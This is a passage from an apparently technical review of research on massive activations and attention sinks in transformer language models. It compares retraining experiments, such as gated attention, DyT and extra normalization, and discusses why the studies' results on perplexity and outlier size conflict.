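Massive activations may still be useful despite these results. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest coordinate from the weights and resumed training, it grew back. When they made it too large, training removed 73 percent of the excess. Training removed nearly as much, 71 percent, when they instead enlarged 16 coordinates to increase the vector's overall size by the same amount. Training therefore seems to regulate the size of the first token's whole vector rather than any one coordinate.

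The size of the first token's vector could matter for training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so it receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides these gradients by the size of the vector, so a large vector keeps them small. In ablations of single coordinates, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the vector's size, as expected under this account. The large size would then serve to stabilize training rather than to help the finished network compute its output. But the controlled experiments used a very small model, and McClendon and colleagues didn't test whether massive activations also act as attention biases.

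### Where the results conflict

The retraining experiments are easier to compare when we list what could still do the job after each change.

| Change | Largest model | Quality, changed and baseline | What could still do the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit attention biases | Small GPT-2 | Same | The learned key and value |
| Extra normalization after blocks | 7B | Perplexity 9.8 and 10.1 | Sinks formed by other means |
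| Context-dependent gates on attention | 7B | Perplexity 10.0 and 10.1 | The gates |
| Scaling vector before normalization | 24.6B | Loss 1.954 and 1.957 (at 2B) | Large values inside the normalization |
| Separate answer stream | 290M | Perplexity between 55.4 and 57.7 for all | The remaining outlier |

Each row reports a single run per configuration, so differences of 0.1 in perplexity or 0.003 in loss mean little. Tenfold changes in activations are much less likely to be noise. Every method that shrank large activations without much harm to performance left the network another way to do the same job. These experiments therefore show that large activations are replaceable, but they can't show that the network doesn't need that job done.

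Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Sun, Canziani and colleagues say massive activations aren't functionally necessary, by which they mean that other designs work equally well without them. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* calls "outlier-driven rescaling" essential in its subtitle, yet its best model rescales with gates and has much smaller outliers. That result supports both the claim that rescaling is important and Sun, Canziani and colleagues' claim that outliers aren't the only way to do it.

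The results for DyT conflict. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that replacing normalization with DyT changed perplexity from 10.1 to 10.0, and concluded that normalization can be removed without harm. *A Unified View* found that the same replacement raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, which corresponds to a perplexity about 29 percent higher, and concluded that removing normalization damages training.

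The learning rate is a plausible reason. *A Unified View* trained its standard model at 0.0043, a rate at which DyT diverged. DyT without gates converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used 0.0003 for their baseline. DyT may do well at low rates but fail at the higher rates that benefit a normalized model. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable between models of different sizes, so this needs a direct test of both designs in the same model, each at several learning rates and with several seeds.

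The two studies also disagree about how much gated attention reduces the largest activation. It fell from 3,818 to 202 in one and only from 6,000 to 2,800 in the other. *A Unified View* attributes what remained to outlier dimensions, which gates on attention don't replace. The higher learning rate may also have contributed, since He and colleagues found that lower rates reduce outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only the largest value in each model, which could come from either an outlier dimension or a massive activation. Measuring the top coordinate's size at the first token and at all other tokens would show which of the two the gates removed.
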